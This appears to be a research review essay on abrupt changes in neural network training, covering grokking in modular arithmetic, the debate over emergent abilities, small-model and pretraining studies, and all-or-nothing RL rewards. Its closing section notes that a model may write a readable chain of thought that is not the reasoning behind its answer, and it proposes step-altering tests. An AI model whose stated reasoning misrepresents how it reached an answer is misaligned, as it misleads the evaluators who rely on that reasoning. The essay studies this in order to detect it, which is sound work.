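Two other papers treat size differently. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies finite-size scaling to the moment of transition during training. Its theory predicts that the transition narrows as a power of p, and the exponent that best aligned 350 runs was close to the predicted one. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) keeps p at 97 and varies the network, from 2 to 12 layers and from 32 to 768 numbers per vector. Bi and colleagues object that varying network size compares different models instead of enlarging one system.

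The studies of the other seven cases did not run a comparable test. Raventós and colleagues expected the change from recall to inference to sharpen with more data, but this was an extrapolation. In the parity task, greedy decoding would switch just as abruptly in a network of any size, so the change is sharp but is not a phase transition in the physical sense. Almost all the evidence for a true phase transition therefore comes from modular arithmetic, and that evidence is incomplete.

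### What a claim of a sharp change should supply

A researcher can show that a strategy changes sharply without proving a phase transition, but a steep curve alone is not enough. The conditions have to be close together near the boundary. One can start with widely spaced conditions, then add closely spaced ones around the change, as Bi and colleagues did. Each condition also needs many seeds, and the results should show individual runs as well as their average.

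To show that the strategy has changed, researchers need to intervene on models from both sides of the boundary. Bi's experiment has closely spaced conditions and many seeds, but its main evidence is a summary of the representations, which doesn't show what the answers depend on. Interventions also need controls. Garcia (2026) warns in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the format of a written solution can distort tests that corrupt its steps and measure the loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues guarded against one such problem by swapping the order of the expressions.

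Finally, the results should appear on linear axes, at least alongside any logarithmic ones. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, the last 90,000 steps take up a fifth of the width. An improvement spread evenly over those steps looks like a late jump, but on a linear axis it would span nine-tenths of the width. Logarithmic axes are useful for checking a power law such as the one for the image classifiers, but they can't show how abrupt a change is in training steps or examples.

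## What small-model transitions imply about emergence in large models

The debate about emergence began with charts on which test scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights to beat chance on a similar arithmetic test.

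The paper also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, it found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose accuracy was near chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this warning into a general objection. If each token is independently right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is completely right with probability p^L, as in the earlier example of ten-digit answers. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy on ten-digit answers from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2 to 0.5.

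To see how this affects a chart, take an invented example in which the loss per digit halves each time the model gets ten times larger.

| Model size (weights) | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Wrong digits out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
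| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the two smallest models could hardly add at all. The size of the test also matters, because on 100 questions the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, even though it gets nearly half the digits right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps in accuracy, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The team also deliberately produced jumps in image networks through their choice of metric.

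To explain a jump in a benchmark's average score, the multiple-choice part of the argument must also assume that models start getting many questions right at about the same size. If a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if they cross the halfway point at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The scoring rule alone doesn't explain why many questions would cross at about the same size.

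The GPT-3 test also used only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the second largest. A smooth line through four points can't rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes. The same gap weakens the original claim, since the jump could be a gradual rise across sizes that nobody tested.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers evidence against the objection that emergence is an artifact of discontinuous metrics. It compares partly trained models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The same pattern appeared in two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

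That bend is hard to attribute to scoring, but it may reflect something narrower than new knowledge, such as learning to connect an answer with its letter. In experiments with different random seeds, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that a jump on MMLU came mostly from learning the answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

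### What a smoother score cannot settle

The objection concerns the shape of a curve, so it works well against the claim that a model suddenly learned to add, if the evidence is a chart of exact-match scores. It isn't evidence about whether small and large models add in the same way.

Small transformers show that a model can change its strategy gradually. In modular addition, a smoother measure would have revealed the gradual growth of the rotation circuit, but the model still went from recalling answers to computing them.

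In other cases, no score on ordinary questions would distinguish the strategies, such as stepwise and skip-step reasoning on clean chains of arithmetic. Some jumps also remain when the score changes. When Rosie Zhao's team replaced accuracy with a measure based on the loss, their addition models still fell into two clusters.

A smooth pretraining loss is weak evidence against abrupt changes, because it averages over everything in the training text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The overall loss falls by about 0.0002, too little to notice on a chart. If a model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, the overall curve can be smooth even though each one appears abruptly.

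A claim of emergence should therefore specify whether it is about a score, predictability or the model's method. A better metric is often enough to test a claim about a score, and sometimes one about predictability. To test a claim about the method, researchers have to look inside the model or intervene on its inputs.

### A small language model that learns to write words

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a model that learns language instead of arithmetic. They trained a character-level transformer with eight layers and 3.6 million weights on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

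Around epochs 230–250 of 600, several measures changed together. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. For example, the fragments "y" and "yo" became rarer as the whole word "you" became common. The training and validation losses had no visible break at that point.

The main statistical evidence comes from dividing the output into windows of 21 words and counting the correct ones in each. Hong and Hong then calculated

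D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts.

If words occur independently and rarely, their counts follow a Poisson distribution and D is close to 1. A lower D means the counts are more even than a Poisson distribution would produce. D for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while D for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong interpret this exchange as a sign of internal reorganisation.

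There is a simpler explanation. Suppose that each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The mean count is then 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so

D = 1 − q for correct words, and D = q for incorrect words.

The two values are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of the words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are correct. They therefore swap as the model gets more words right, whatever method it uses. The second statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, changes for the same reason. These measures are not independent, and they add little to the observation that the model began to write more real words. The simple formula does not explain why D for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition.

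Hong and Hong chose their measures partly to avoid all-or-nothing scores, but the label "correct" is all-or-nothing, since one wrong letter usually makes a word wrong. If the probability of each letter being right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct three-letter words rises from 51% to 86%. The decoding method could sharpen the change further. The paper specifies both a temperature of 1 and greedy decoding, which are incompatible. If decoding was greedy, a small shift in probabilities could replace one frequent word with another everywhere, much as a small shift switched the parity models from short answers to long ones.

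The study shows a fairly quick change in output within a training run, consistent across all five seeds. It does not show that the model changed strategy, and Hong and Hong acknowledge that the link between their statistics and the model's internals is open. One could test that link by altering characters further and further back in the text and comparing how much context each prediction depends on before and after epoch 240. The study also used a single model size, so it provides no direct evidence about abilities that appear as models grow.

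### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Large models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they get little of the long repetition that precedes grokking in modular arithmetic. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a comparable delay in OLMoE, an openly available model with 7 billion weights. They tested ten checkpoints from its training on mathematics, code, common sense and science, using 10,000 training samples and 10,000 benchmark questions for each area.

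Li and colleagues call a training sample "memorised" once its loss is low and stays low. Benchmark accuracy typically began to rise steadily some time after the model had memorised many related samples, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code. The model did not begin to generalise all at once, so they describe grokking in pretraining as local, with different groups of data going through it at different times.

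Their clearest charts partly depend on how they grouped the benchmark questions. They sorted questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy has to reach 100% at that checkpoint, even if the model learned each question independently. They also focused on questions that the model had learned by the end of training. A sharp rise in these groups is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

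The internal measurements don't have this particular problem. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, the experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled each training sample. After the loss had settled, related samples came to use more similar sequences of experts. The difference between those sequences correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, while validation loss tracked accuracy much less closely.

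These correlations come from fewer than ten checkpoints, because the analysis left out those before accuracy began to rise. Two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. The routing results suggest that the model keeps reorganising its computation while the loss barely changes, but they don't identify an old method and a new one.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked individual attention heads across ten checkpoints in each of three models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, which each use about a billion weights per token. Many heads in trained language models direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever the text contains. In OLMo, the share of such heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the other two models it rose gradually, even though OLMoE was trained on the same collection of text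 as OLMo.

The jump here may also be less sudden than it appears, because the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart and closer checkpoints might show a gradual rise. That gap is about 5% of OLMo's training, but half of all the text Pythia trained on. And a head that attends to the first token isn't a method of solving a task, so this change in attention isn't clearly a change of strategy.

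Xu also studied induction heads, which carry out the copying pattern that the small Markov-chain models used for inference. In OLMo and OLMoE, these heads formed much earlier, after about 20 billion tokens. Of all the heads that did the copying either when the circuit formed or at the end, only about a third did it at both points. Parts of a network can therefore be replaced while the kind of computation stays the same, which is another reason not to infer a new strategy from internal changes alone.

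The best causal evidence from language models also concerns induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit, which normally takes two. One-layer models then developed an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Unlike a correlation, this result is evidence that the formation of a particular mechanism causes an abrupt improvement.

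### When the reward is all-or-nothing

Some of the most abrupt changes appear when researchers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to write programs for Manufactoria, a puzzle in which machines sort robots by coloured tape. They invented the programming language for the task, so the model could not have seen it before. They used 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before this training, the model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

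Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed, because no attempt earned it. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This reward rose but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing abruptly to nearly 100%.

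The scoring objection applies here only in part. A program that passes nine of ten test cases gets no credit, so the chart of complete solutions hides some progress. But the same all-or-nothing score also trains the model. Each training step uses 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If 0.01% of attempts succeed, there is one success about every 13 steps. At 1%, there are nearly eight per step. More successes give the model more to learn from, which leads to more successes, so a strict score can produce a real acceleration in learning.

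Other work supports this account. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when reinforcement learning uses tasks of mixed length and the next length is much harder than the last, performance goes through a long plateau and then rises rapidly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold, in small-scale experiments, in the number of groups of attempts likely to contain a success with a new action. Below the threshold, training strengthened the model's existing tendencies. Above it, the model adopted the new action and applied it to other rules.

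Sun's result is good evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can gain an ability quickly during fine-tuning. It is less certain that the model found a new method at the moment of the jump, since it may have found most of the method during the partial-credit stage and then become reliable at it. Comparing the programs it wrote just before and just after the jump would help show which happened.

### Whether the small-model results transfer

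Hong and Hong believe that such reorganisations are a general feature of language-model training. The best support for this view is that researchers have found induction heads forming in models of very different sizes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that when they form in training doesn't depend on model size. The paper leaves open whether the same is true of other transitions.

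There are good reasons to doubt that these transitions carry over to large models. Small models see the same examples repeatedly and often have only one rule to learn, while large ones learn many things together from varied text. Li and colleagues list these differences and had to redefine memorisation and generalisation before they could look for grokking. The numbers transfer even less well than the general pattern. In the 2026 study of new actions, a formula fitted to 13 training recipes predicted a left-out recipe that lay between the others, but it failed for new model sizes. If that formula can't be extended from one small model to another, we can't use a threshold from modular addition to predict where a language model will change.

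Mechanisms seem more likely than thresholds to transfer to large models, because competition between a quick solution and a better one, or learning that speeds up after the first successes, doesn't depend on the details of modular arithmetic. Small models can suggest which mechanisms to look for in a large model and which interventions would find them, but they can't show that those mechanisms are there.

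Forecasts based on the language models themselves may be more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this effect varies with the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers could predict whether an ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Such a forecast doesn't require knowing the model's strategy, but it covers only a small increase in computation.

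### Why rankings of commercial models don't test the claim

In 2026, scores on some individual benchmarks rose abruptly, while a combined index of model capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI rose steadily. Neither pattern proves whether emergence occurred.

An index that averages many benchmarks can hide jumps in individual ones. If 40 benchmarks each jumped from 0 to 100 at different times, their average would rise in steps of only 2.5 points. A single benchmark's score can also jump when models improve gradually, particularly if the benchmark gives no partial credit or if most of its questions are about equally hard.

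Commercial models also differ in too many ways at once. A new release may have a different size, different training data, more reinforcement learning and better tools than the one before, and its developer may have trained it on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Months can pass between releases, so even gradual progress can look like a jump. There is usually only one finished model of each kind, so the variation between seeds can't be measured. A proper test requires training many otherwise identical models at closely spaced sizes, which would be extremely expensive at this scale.

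### Consequences for testing models

Two methods that give the same answers have the same accuracy, so a developer who changes the training data slightly and sees the same score may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. As with the sorting transformers, the difference may appear only on longer or unusual inputs. Evaluators should therefore include questions on which plausible methods would give different answers, and repeat them after each round of training.

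Researchers have to think of the plausible methods first. They can do that for sorting or modular addition, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a large model might write a program or answer a medical question. Internal measurements could help find unexpected changes, but researchers would first have to use them to predict a jump, not just explain one afterwards.

Like the small transformers trained on noisy steps, a large model may write a readable chain of thought that isn't the reasoning that produced its answer. Evaluators can check this in large models too by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes, preferably on both short and long problems, since long ones are harder to solve without the steps.

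Such a test also has limits. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error, as a careful reasoner should. The result may also not apply to other kinds of problems. Xin's largest model followed altered steps in the box-swapping task, but it might not use its steps on a question that is easy for it.
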